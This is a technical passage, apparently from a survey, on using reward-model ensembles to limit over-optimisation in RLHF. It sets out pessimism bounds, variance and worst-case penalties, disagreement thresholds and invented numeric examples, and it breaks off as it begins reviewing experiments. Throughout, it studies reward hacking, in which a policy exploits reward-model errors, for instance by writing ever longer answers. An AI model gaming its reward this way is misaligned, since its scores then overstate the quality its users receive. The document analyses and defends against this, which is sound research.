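The ambiguity identity describes one set of trained members. Developers also want to know what to expect before they train any. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the expected error of an ensemble from its members' bias, variance and covariance. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give the result for noise-free data as

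expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance.

The expectation averages over the random draw of training data and the random choices in training. Bias is the gap between the members' expected score and the true reward. Variance is how much one member's score changes from draw to draw, and covariance is how much two members' scores change together.

Brown and colleagues point out that an equivalent formula appears in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Owning shares in many companies protects an investor against the failure of one company but not against a fall in the whole market. Similarly, averaging many ensemble members removes only the errors specific to each member.

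Brown and colleagues also worked out which of these terms contribute to disagreement. When all members have the same expected score, as they do if they differ only in random seeds or bootstrap samples, their result simplifies to

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/M) · (variance − covariance).

The expected error can be rewritten as bias² + covariance + (variance − covariance)/M. In a large ensemble, disagreement measures variance − covariance, which is the part of the error that averaging has already removed. The error left in the average score is bias² + covariance. Bias does not affect disagreement, and if the variance stays the same, a higher covariance raises the error but lowers the disagreement.

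The data error that Sluijterman and colleagues estimated is a covariance in this sense, and it made up nearly half of each ensemble member's variance on their data about concrete. Their model left out bias, which in a reward model would include a general preference among labellers for long answers.

These formulas are for squared error, whereas reward models learn from preferences through a logarithmic loss. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves exact decompositions into bias, variance and diversity for a wide range of losses, including the cross-entropy loss used in Bradley-Terry training.

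### A condition that protects the policy

An uncertainty estimate gives a guarantee if it is an upper bound on the error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy must learn from a fixed dataset. Optimising a language model against a finished reward model is the simplest case of this setting, with one response and one reward per prompt.

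Let r̂ be the learned score and Γ an error margin that may differ from response to response. The condition is

|r̂ − r*| ≤ Γ for every prompt and every response.

Jin and colleagues require this to hold everywhere at once with high probability over the draw of the dataset. Write E_π for the average over responses from a policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest average of r̂ − Γ. For any comparison policy π,

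E_π[r*] ≤ E_π[r̂ + Γ] = E_π[r̂ − Γ] + 2E_π[Γ] (the margin covers the error on π's responses)

E_π[r̂ − Γ] ≤ E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] (π̂ maximises this quantity)

E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ≤ E_π̂[r*] (the margin covers the error on π̂'s responses)

Together these give E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ 2E_π[Γ]. The policy that maximises the score minus the margin falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the comparison policy's average margin. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the best possible policy and for tasks with many steps, but the same argument holds for any comparison policy.

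The bound does not depend on the margin at the responses the search found. If developers maximise r̂ alone, the same steps bound the shortfall by E_π[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The term E_π̂[Γ] can be very large, because a search for high scores tends to end at responses whose scores are far too high. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. The policy and the errors depend on the same dataset, so the policy favours options that happen to look good in that dataset.

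Their illustration is a choice among options whose rewards are known only from noisy samples. In an example with invented numbers, one option has a true reward of 1 and 10,000 samples, while 100 others have a true reward of 0 and one sample each. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest sample average among the 100 will typically be about 2.5, so choosing the option with the highest average almost always gives one with a true reward of 0. Subtracting a margin of 4/√N from each average, where N is the number of samples, gives the good option a score of about 0.96 and the best of the others about −1.5. With a probability above 99%, all 101 averages are within this margin of their true rewards.

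The initial policy is the most useful comparison policy for studying over-optimisation. Developers often collect preference comparisons on its responses, so its average margin can be small. If that average is 0.1, the true reward cannot end up more than 0.2 below its initial value, however far the search goes. A KL penalty with weight λ adds at most λ · KL(π ‖ initial policy) to the bound, and this term is zero when π is the initial policy.

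The condition is demanding because the margin must cover any overestimate that the search for π̂ could find, and nobody knows in advance which responses the search will reach. A margin that is valid for 99.9% of responses is not enough if an optimiser can find the rest. For the comparison policy, the margin must cover the error only on that policy's own responses.

### The linear case

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a valid margin for a reward model learned from preferences. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The features could be the outputs of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, in which case training fits only the weights of a new last layer.

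Fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss determines them well in some directions of feature space and badly in others. The matrix Σ records which. It is the average, over all n comparisons, of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. Apart from a small correction that keeps Σ invertible, the margin for a policy whose average features differ from a reference vector v by u is

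Γ = constant × √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

With a single feature, √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is |u|/s, where s is the typical difference between two compared responses. Suppose the feature is length and compared responses typically differ by 50 words. A policy whose answers are 900 words longer than the reference has a margin 18 times as large as one whose answers are 50 words longer. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves both margins. If the compared responses never differed in a feature, s is zero and the margin is infinite.

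The reference vector deals with the undetermined constant in the scores. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The weight on the first feature cancels in every comparison, so the data leave each response's score completely uncertain, even though they may determine the difference between the scores very well. Subtracting one response's features from both removes that weight from the scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

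They also constructed a problem with four possible responses in which maximising the fitted score leaves a shortfall of at least 0.1 in expected true reward at every dataset size above one comparison. With the margin subtracted, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The proof requires the true reward to lie in the model class, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly for all responses. This assumption makes the margin valid far from the data, because if the same weights apply everywhere, comparisons of short answers are also evidence about long ones. The margin can't be used to detect when the assumption fails, because Σ depends only on which pairs the labellers compared and not on how well a linear formula describes the true reward.

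Zhu and colleagues concede that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They mention a penalty for distance from the initial policy as one substitute, and they regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for the penalty.

### Why the members' spread is not automatically a margin

In the linear case, an ensemble could provide the margin. With enough data, the weights of members trained on bootstrap samples vary around the fitted weights about as widely as the fitted weights vary around the true ones. A suitable multiple of the members' standard deviation would then cover the error. Jain and Bates prove that bootstrap ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty correctly under the same assumption, that the model can represent the truth exactly.

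Without that assumption, the error can exceed any multiple of the spread. The ambiguity identity allows an error of any size when the spread is zero, and every multiple of zero is zero. Some methods assume that this problem does not arise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the value of actions on which an ensemble of value estimates or a group of human annotators disagree. It assumes, among other things, that a function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires that the variance track true epistemic uncertainty.

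There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the spread of large networks' predictions measures uncertainty about the truth. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models, which are simplified networks whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while only the output layer learns. They gave each ensemble member more hidden units than training examples, so that it could fit the data exactly, and trained all members on the same data with different random units.

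The average of infinitely many such members is equivalent to a single, infinitely wide model. The members' variance on an input is therefore the expected squared gap between a finite-width model and the infinitely wide one. It indicates how much a prediction would change if the model were larger. The infinitely wide model can itself be wrong, and the variance does not include that error.

Earlier analyses reached a more favourable result by assuming that the random features follow a normal distribution. The ensemble's variance is then proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating uncertainty. Dern and colleagues argue that the features of real networks do not follow this distribution. Random-feature models are also a simplification, so their theorem does not settle what the spread of a reward model ensemble measures. However, they cite experiments with full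 image classifiers in which an ensemble of four networks made much the same predictions on each input as one network four times as wide, including on inputs unlike the training data.

### A trend that reverses outside the data

An ensemble can fail even when nothing is wrong with its training. In an invented example, let x be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and suppose the responses in the comparisons have between 50 and 150 words, so x runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Readers want fuller answers up to 300 words and then lose patience, so the true reward is x up to x = 3 and 6 − x beyond.

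Within the range of the data, the true reward at length x is exactly x. Five ensemble members fit straight lines through zero with slopes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. Their average slope is 1, which is correct, and the variance is 0.004. At length x, the average score is therefore x and the variance is 0.004x².

| Length in words | Average score | Standard deviation | Average − 0.5 × variance | True reward |
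|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.19 | 2.98 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.63 | 9.8 | −4 |
| 25,000 | 250 | 15.8 | 125 | −244 |

At 1,000 words, the ensemble's average score is too high by 14, which is 22 times the standard deviation across its members. The disagreement grows with distance from the data, as it should, but far more slowly than the error.

Suppose that developers subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score, a rule known as the variance penalty. With a weight of 0.5, the quantity to maximise is x − 0.002x², which peaks at x = 250. The penalty stops the search at 25,000 words, where the true reward is −244. In general, if the slopes have mean m and variance v and the penalty has weight w, the peak is at

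x = m/(2wv).

A peak at x = 3 requires a weight of about 42, but developers could not find this weight from their data. The right weight would be 62.5 if readers lost patience at 200 words and about 21 if they did so at 600. The comparisons and the five ensemble members would be the same in all these cases, because no response in the data exceeds 150 words.

More data of the same kind would make things worse, because the members would agree more closely on a slope that is correct only for short answers. If four times as many comparisons halved the standard deviation of the slopes, as they might for members trained on bootstrap samples, the peak would move from 25,000 words to 100,000.

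The theorem of Jin and colleagues still holds in this example, but optimisation makes the responses worse. A margin proportional to the standard deviation must be about 32 standard deviations to cover the error at every length, which makes it Γ = 2x. The score minus the margin is then −x, so the search selects an empty response, with a true reward of 0. A typical 100-word response has a true reward of 1, and the shortfall of 1 is within the theorem's limit of 2Γ = 4. The linear margin of Zhu and colleagues fails because the true reward, which bends at 300 words, is not in the model class. With enough comparisons, that margin becomes very small at 1,000 words.

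### A feature the data leave undetermined

Disagreement works far better when the data contain no evidence on a feature. Suppose x is now the amount of verse in a response, and no response in the comparisons contained any. Nothing in training pushes the members towards a common slope, so five of them might end up with slopes of 2, −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. A search against only the member with slope 2 would produce as much verse as possible.

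Averaging helps, since the average slope is only 0.2, but the average still rises with x, so a strong search would still add verse without limit. The variance of the slopes is 1.06, so with the same weight of 0.5 the penalised score peaks at x = 0.2/1.06, or about 0.19. The penalty stops the search there, at less than a thousandth of the value of x where it stopped the search for length.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a case of this kind in an environment small enough to list every state. The data did little to constrain the learned reward in states they did not cover, and single networks gave some of those states spuriously high rewards. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on such a reward, some did worse than the policies trained alongside it. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well. Averaging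 was enough without any penalty, presumably because the networks gave their spurious rewards to different states.

Stopping early also loses reward if readers do like verse. If the true slope is 2, the policy gains about 0.38 and misses what it would have gained by writing more verse. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a comparison policy that writes a lot of verse has a large average margin, which makes the bound on the shortfall correspondingly weak.

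Disagreement therefore limits a search in directions that the data leave undetermined, but not along trends that the data support and that reverse somewhere beyond them. Both occur at once in a real reward model, and no single penalty weight suits both. A weight of 42 is enough to stop the growth in length at 300 words, but it would also stop the verse at x = 0.002 and so rule out nearly any change that the data do not already cover. Length is a realistic example because Gao and colleagues mention it as the pattern that holds in the training range and fails outside it. The formulas above do not explain why separately trained networks extend such a pattern in the same way, which depends on how they learn.

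### Estimating the spread from a few members

Small ensembles also give only a rough estimate of their own spread. For normally distributed scores, the variance estimated from K members has a relative standard error of

√(2/(K − 1)).

With five members, the error in the estimated variance is about 71%, as Hahami and colleagues calculate. They describe three to ten members as typical for reward models, but the error is still 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. The standard deviation is easier to estimate, with an error of about 34% for five members. With so few members, the formula for the variance also matters. The length example divides by five, while the usual estimate for a sample divides by K − 1 = 4, which raises the standard deviation at 1,000 words from 0.63 to 0.71.

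The estimated spread can be too large or too small, and a search favours responses for which it is too small. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is below a quarter of its true value for about 9% of responses. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws could therefore include around 90 responses whose penalty is less than a quarter of what it should be. Selection would favour these responses less if the draws resembled one another, because the same five members score every draw and the estimation errors would then be similar.

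An ensemble of five reward models can also disagree in only a few directions. If the members share one set of d features and differ only in their last-layer weights, their disagreement about a response comes entirely from the differences between their weight vectors, which span at most four dimensions. In the remaining dimensions of feature space, at least d − 4 of them, all five members agree exactly, even if the data contain no evidence there. For a language model, d may be several thousand. Fine-tuning the whole network gives each member somewhat different features, so the members would no longer agree exactly, but how much they disagree in these dimensions depends on how much fine-tuning changes the features they share from pretraining.

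## Penalties and stopping rules based on disagreement

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both require a single score for each response, so developers who train five reward models have to combine five scores into one. They can include a penalty for disagreement in the combined score, or they can use the average score and reject any response on which the models differ too much. Both rules use only the models' scores.

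### Five ways to combine the scores

Using the mean reward relies on the members' errors largely cancelling. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) does not treat it as a conservative rule. If one member of five overrates a response by 10 points and the others are right, the mean overrates it by 2, so a search can still exploit that member's error.

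They proposed two stricter rules. The worst-case rule uses the lowest member's score as the reward. It has no weight to tune, but one member that wrongly gives a good response a low score is enough to rule that response out. The variance penalty uses

mean − w · variance,

and a weight w of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues used the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. They also tried the minimum, which they found inferior overall. The median assumes that at least three members of five are roughly right, and it ignores how far off the others are.

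The three penalising rules differ in how the penalty grows. For five normally distributed scores, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst-case rule subtracts about as much as the mean-minus-standard-deviation rule. The worst-case penalty grows with the size of the ensemble, averaging 1.54 standard deviations for ten members and 1.97 for 25. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With a weight of 0.5, the variance penalty is smaller than one standard deviation when the standard deviation is below 2, and larger when it is above 2.

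In an invented example, five members score three responses to the same prompt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Mean | 1.38 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Median | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Worst case | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.66 | 1.03 | 2.00 |

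The mean and the median rank A above B, and the other three rules rank B above A. The right choice depends on whether the fifth member's score of −1.0 for A is correct. If it is, the other four members badly overrate A. If it is a mistake, choosing B loses almost a point of true reward. The ambiguity identity implies that some members are wrong about A, but not which ones, so using a penalising rule means assuming the worse case. The variance penalty switches from A to B at a weight of about 0.24.

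C is a bad response that all five members overrate, and every rule prefers it to both A and B. Raising the penalty weight w does not help, because the members differ even less on C than on B, so C's lead over B grows. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which every member scored a long assistant reply positively, although it did not answer the user and its true reward was low.

### When the lowest score is safe

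Coste and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. For a single response, one such member is enough to keep the lowest score from exceeding the true reward. But a search compares many responses, so there must be such a member for every response the search can reach, although it can be a different member each time. This condition fails for response C, which every member overestimates.

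Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Let m be the lowest score, r* the true reward, and π̂ the policy with the highest average m. For any comparison policy π,

E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[m] ≥ E_π[m] = E_π[r*] − E_π[r* − m].

The optimised policy's true reward can therefore fall below the comparison policy's by as much as the lowest score underrates the comparison policy's responses. Suppose the initial policy's responses have an average true reward of 1 and an average lowest score of 0.2. Optimisation could lower the true reward to 0.2 while the lowest score rises, even if the members never all overrate the same response. Like the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, this one gives a lower bound on the true reward, and the bound is high only if the lowest score is accurate on ordinary responses.

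The condition fails more often when the members' errors are more closely correlated. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. If each member's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single reward model would overrate about 1,980 of those responses by more than a point. All five members would overrate the same response by that much in only about one case if their errors are independent, but in nearly 190 cases if the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5. The worst-case rule then tends to select from those 190 because even their lowest scores are inflated.

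### A common zero for every member

The comparison between A and B also assumes that the five members' scores have the same zero point. Preference data do not set one, because adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not change how well they fit the data.

If the fifth member's scores for this prompt were all 5 points higher, A would get 4.0 and B would get 6.2. The member would still score B 2.2 points above A, but the lowest score would now be 1.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so the worst-case rule would switch to A. The variance penalty would also switch to A, with 2.04 for A and −0.13 for B. If instead the first two members' scores rose by 10 and the third and fourth members' scores fell by 10, the fifth member would supply the median for both responses, and the median rule would switch from A to B. Only the mean's choice is unaffected by such shifts, because shifting any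 member's scores changes the mean by the same amount for every response to the prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the free constant in each member's scores during training by adding a regulariser, the squared sum of a pair's scores, to the loss. This term is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, so a member that scores a pair 1 and 3 and a member that scores it 11 and 13 would both move to −1 and 1. Reward models trained on grades for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant and need no adjustment.

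The regulariser puts the zero at the midpoint of each training pair, and this choice affects the result. If A and B were a training pair and the centring were exact, A's scores would become 0.5, 0.35, 0.65, 0.45 and −1.1, and B's would be the same numbers with opposite signs. The variances would then be equal, so the variance penalty would choose A, which has the higher mean. The worst-case rule would still choose B, because B's lowest score would be −0.65 and A's would be −1.1. When members learn from comparisons, their disagreement about a response is always relative to some other response. Subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt at least makes that comparison explicit.

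### One formula for three of the rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the mean, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. Their derivation imagines an adversary who reweights the members to make the reward as low as possible but pays a price for moving away from equal weights. With K members, scores rᵢ and weights qᵢ that add up to 1, the effective reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach for

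Σ qᵢrᵢ + β · Σ qᵢ log(K·qᵢ).

The first sum is the weighted average score. The second is the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, and β is its price (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). Setting the derivative for each weight to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1, makes qᵢ proportional to e^(−rᵢ/β), so low scores get more weight. Substituting these weights back into the expression cancels the terms in rᵢ and leaves

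effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)).

When β is large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean. The adversary cannot afford to move away from equal weights. When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average and the formula gives the minimum, which is the worst-case rule. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly

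μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with w = 1/(2β). For response A, whose five scores are far from normally distributed, the exact formula and the variance penalty agree only when β is large.

| β | Exact effective reward of A | Variance penalty, w = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.79 |

At β = 0.1 the variance penalty gives A a reward of −5.79, although no member scores it below −1.0. The exact formula never goes below the lowest member's score, because it adds a non-negative penalty on the adversary to a weighted average of the members' scores. The variance penalty can go lower because it treats the scores as normally distributed. A normal distribution has an unbounded lower tail, and a small β gives that tail a lot of influence. In general, the gap between the mean and the lowest score grows in proportion to the spread, while the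 variance grows with its square, so a wide enough spread always pushes the penalised reward below every member's score.

Hahami and colleagues regard a reward below every member's score as excessive pessimism that no reweighting of the members can justify. But the true reward may well lie below all five scores, as it does for C. A stronger objection to the variance penalty is that unusually high scores also increase the variance. Suppose four members score a response 1.0 and the fifth scores it 4.0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 1.44, so with a weight of 0.5 the reward is 0.88. A response that all five members score 0.9 gets 0.9. The variance penalty therefore ranks the second response higher, although every member scores the first one higher. Using the mean minus one standard deviation gives the same ranking, by an even larger margin.

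Developers who use the formula still have to choose how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which removes one free parameter, but they concede that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal can give extreme results. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in some of their PPO runs, which would imply a variance weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for best-of-n. The exact formula would then be almost identical to the worst-case rule.

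The derivation assumes pessimism. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by e^(r/β). If developers account for uncertainty in the reward by averaging this factor over the ensemble members, the effective reward becomes +β log(average of e^(rᵢ/β)), which is never below the mean. For response A and β = 1, the effective reward is 1.78. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from Bayesian inference, but choose the pessimistic one to limit the exploitation of errors. For small ensembles, they recommend the variance penalty over the exact formula because a few members give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance.

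### Ending an episode where the models disagree

With a penalty, a high enough average score can outweigh any amount of disagreement. A hard limit on disagreement prevents this. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used such a limit in offline reinforcement learning for simulated robots. It took the reward function as known and used an ensemble of dynamics models, networks that predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. The policy trained on these predictions and could learn to exploit their errors.

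The idealised version of MOReL labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the real one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the episode moves permanently to a state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step.

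Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, κ equals R, and a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t as much as one now. If the distribution of starting states is also known, any policy's value in this pessimistic environment exceeds its real value by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)².

A policy that does well in the pessimistic environment must therefore do nearly as well in reality. For long tasks, α must be very small for the bound to be informative. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total values lie between −100 and 100 and the error term is 19,800α, so α must be below about 0.01.

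Pessimism also has a cost. With perfect planning, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

4γRα/(1 − γ)² + (2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. If it never does, the last term is zero. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed cases in which no offline method could do substantially better.

A language model's situation is the reverse, as Hahami and colleagues point out. Adding a token to a text has a certain outcome, and it is the reward that developers have to learn. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward. For a response that gets a single score, a similar bound takes only a few lines. Call a response known if its score r̂ is guaranteed to be within α of its true reward, and give every unknown response a reward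 of −R. The resulting reward is never more than α above the true one. For a comparison policy π it is at most α too low on known responses and at most 2R too low on unknown ones. The policy that maximises it therefore falls short of π by at most

2α + 2R · (share of π's responses that are unknown).

With α = 0.1, R = 5 and 2% of the initial policy's responses unknown, optimisation can lower the true reward by at most 0.4. The number of unknown responses elsewhere does not matter, because optimisation does not push the policy towards them.

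Nobody can compute the idealised detector, because it requires the true dynamics. In practice Kidambi and colleagues trained four dynamics models with different initial weights and data orders, and measured

disagreement = the largest distance between any two members' predictions.

A state and action counted as unknown if the four models' disagreement exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the mean disagreement across the dataset plus k standard deviations. Values of k were tried in steps of 5, until the threshold equalled the largest disagreement in the data. Such settings were chosen by running policies in the real environment. The theorem's guarantee does not carry over to this detector, since four models can agree on a wrong prediction.

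The safeguard nevertheless worked well on robots. Without it, policies for three of the four robots got worse after a few hundred training steps, much as over-optimised language models do. With it, real performance rose almost steadily, and the value in the pessimistic environment never substantially exceeded the real value.

The invented length example from the previous section shows why a hard limit can succeed where a penalty fails. The data ended at 150 words and the true reward peaked at 300, but a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 didn't stop the search until 25,000 words. The largest gap between two members was 0.2 for every hundred words, so it reached 0.3 at the edge of the data. A threshold of 0.3 on this gap would stop the search at 150 words, with a true reward of 1.5 instead of −244. The threshold works because disagreement grows with distance from the data, even though the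 disagreement is far smaller than the error. But the threshold also rules out answers of 200 or 300 words, which readers would have preferred.

### A soft penalty for the same problem

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) developed a softer method at the same time. It subtracts a multiple of an error estimate u from the reward at each step and lets the episode continue. If u is at least as large as the dynamics model's error for every state and action, and the multiple is chosen to match, the penalised return never exceeds the real one. This guarantee has the same form as that of Jin and colleagues. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This matters little for a language model's response if the reward model scores it only once, at the end.

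Papers on reward model ensembles often cite MOPO as a precedent, but in practice MOPO penalises predicted noise rather than disagreement. Each network predicts both an average next state and the noise around it, and the penalty uses the largest noise estimate from any member. The penalty can therefore be small even when the members predict completely different next states, as long as each one predicts little noise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the penalty's weight for the user to choose.

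MOReL averaged 64.4 across the twelve datasets of a standard benchmark, against 36.6 for MOPO, on a scale where 100 corresponds to an expert policy. MOPO did better only on the four datasets for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and how they train the policy, so this comparison does not show that hard limits are better than soft penalties. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine such components, so developers don't have to choose between the two. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) applied the soft approach to language models, subtracting the reward models' uncertainty from the reward. Unlike Hahami and colleagues' default, it keeps the effects of this penalty and the KL penalty separate.

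Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such uncertainty estimates track the real error. They trained dynamics models on one dataset and tested them on data from other policies for the same robot. The ensemble's standard deviation, which here includes the noise the members predict, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the squared error for HalfCheetah and 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The largest pairwise difference, which MOReL uses, did almost as well, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.77.

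Lu and colleagues then trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The correlation for the standard deviation stayed at 0.79 for Hopper but fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah. So for one of the two robots, disagreement was a poorer guide on the kind of data that a search for errors produces. They also found that successful penalties could be low far from the training data. This is reasonable where the predictions are accurate, but it means a low penalty doesn't show that an input is familiar.

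These correlations are much higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for language reward models, but the studies measured error in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Dynamics models probably benefit from starting with separate random weights and from training on the actual next state, whereas a human comparison gives only a noisy choice between two responses.

### Why the members must stay independent

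In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that a small change in how ensemble members learn can turn a penalty into a bonus. They studied Q-functions, networks that predict the total future reward of taking an action in a state. A Q-function is trained to match the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state, so it learns partly from its own predictions. Many methods train every member on the same pessimistic target, such as one computed from the mean minus the standard deviation of the members' predictions. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead computed each member's target using only that member's predictions, and applied the pessimism after training.

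They analysed both versions for infinitely wide networks. Let ξ be the part of a member's predictions that comes from its random starting weights, and let G be the matrix that carries predictions from later states back to earlier ones. With independent targets, the penalty is √(E[(Gξ)²]), which can't be negative. With shared targets, G multiplies the standard deviations instead, giving G · √(E[ξ²]), which can be negative because G can contain negative numbers. Suppose one row of G is (1, −2) and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. The shared penalty is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the method adds 0.5 to the value of an uncertain action. With independent targets, the penalty is about 0.61 if the two random parts are uncorrelated.

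In a simple linear simulation, 221 of 1,000 random seeds produced such a bonus somewhere in the data. The effect also mattered on standard robot benchmarks. A four-member ensemble that used the mean minus the standard deviation as its shared target did worse than a single network on the easier tasks. Using the minimum as the shared target worked as well as independent training with four members, but did much worse on seven of twelve datasets with 64 members. On tasks where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, both shared versions failed completely, while independent training, which differed by two lines of code, beat the best previous results.

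This flaw does not arise in ordinary preference training, because reward models learn from labels rather than from their own predictions. A similar flaw could arise if developers used an ensemble's combined scores to label new comparisons and then trained every member on those labels, because the members would all learn the same mistakes.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested ensembles that need less compute, including one whose members share a single network except for the last layer. On the maze tasks, these failed with most settings. They also found that ensembles needed extra regularisation when the data came only from expert policies, because members trained without examples of bad actions have no basis for scoring them. Preference data can be similarly narrow if all the compared responses come from one policy.

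### What a calibrated threshold would need

In best-of-n sampling, a developer can discard responses whose reward disagreement exceeds a threshold, then choose the one with the highest average score among the rest. In reinforcement learning, the developer can give responses above the threshold a very low reward, as MOReL does, or stop the run once too many new responses exceed it. The threshold is calibrated if a stated fraction of the responses below it have errors within a stated tolerance.

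Disagreement must first be comparable across prompts. The members' scores need a common zero or, better, a fixed reference response for each prompt. With a reference, the developer subtracts each member's score for the reference from its score for the response, then measures the spread of these differences across members. Otherwise, the same threshold would reject nearly every response to one prompt and none to another because of arbitrary constants in the members' scores.

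It also requires measurements of the true reward. MOReL could run a policy in the real environment, but for a language model the equivalent is fresh human judgement. Setting the threshold from the spread on the training data alone, such as at its 99th percentile, would control how many ordinary responses the rule rejects but would give no information about the reward model's errors on the responses it accepts.

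These judgements must come from responses that the search has selected, at each value of n or each stage of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer instead labels 299 randomly drawn responses below the threshold and finds none with an error beyond the tolerance. This shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such responses have a larger error. But a best-of-n search with 1,000 draws could still find about ten responses with larger errors per prompt, and it favours those whose scores are too high.

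Comparisons are enough for such a check. If the selected responses score 2 points higher than their references on average, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer them 88% of the time. If people prefer them only 60% of the time, the real lead is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the scores are too high by about 1.6. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the 60% is about 5 percentage points, so an error of this size would be easy to detect. But the check measures only the typical error, so it could miss a few very bad responses.

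If the check fails, lowering the threshold may not help. In the example with five members, the standard deviation is 1.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.06 for C. A threshold of 0.5 rejects A, and the search then chooses C. Any threshold low enough to reject C would also reject B.

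## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers don't need to collect human judgements to test whether an ensemble limits over-optimisation. Some use a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, and others choose tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Small reward models against a large one

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The gold reward model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion parameters. The proxy reward models also came from Pythia and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. An ensemble normally had five members of the same size.

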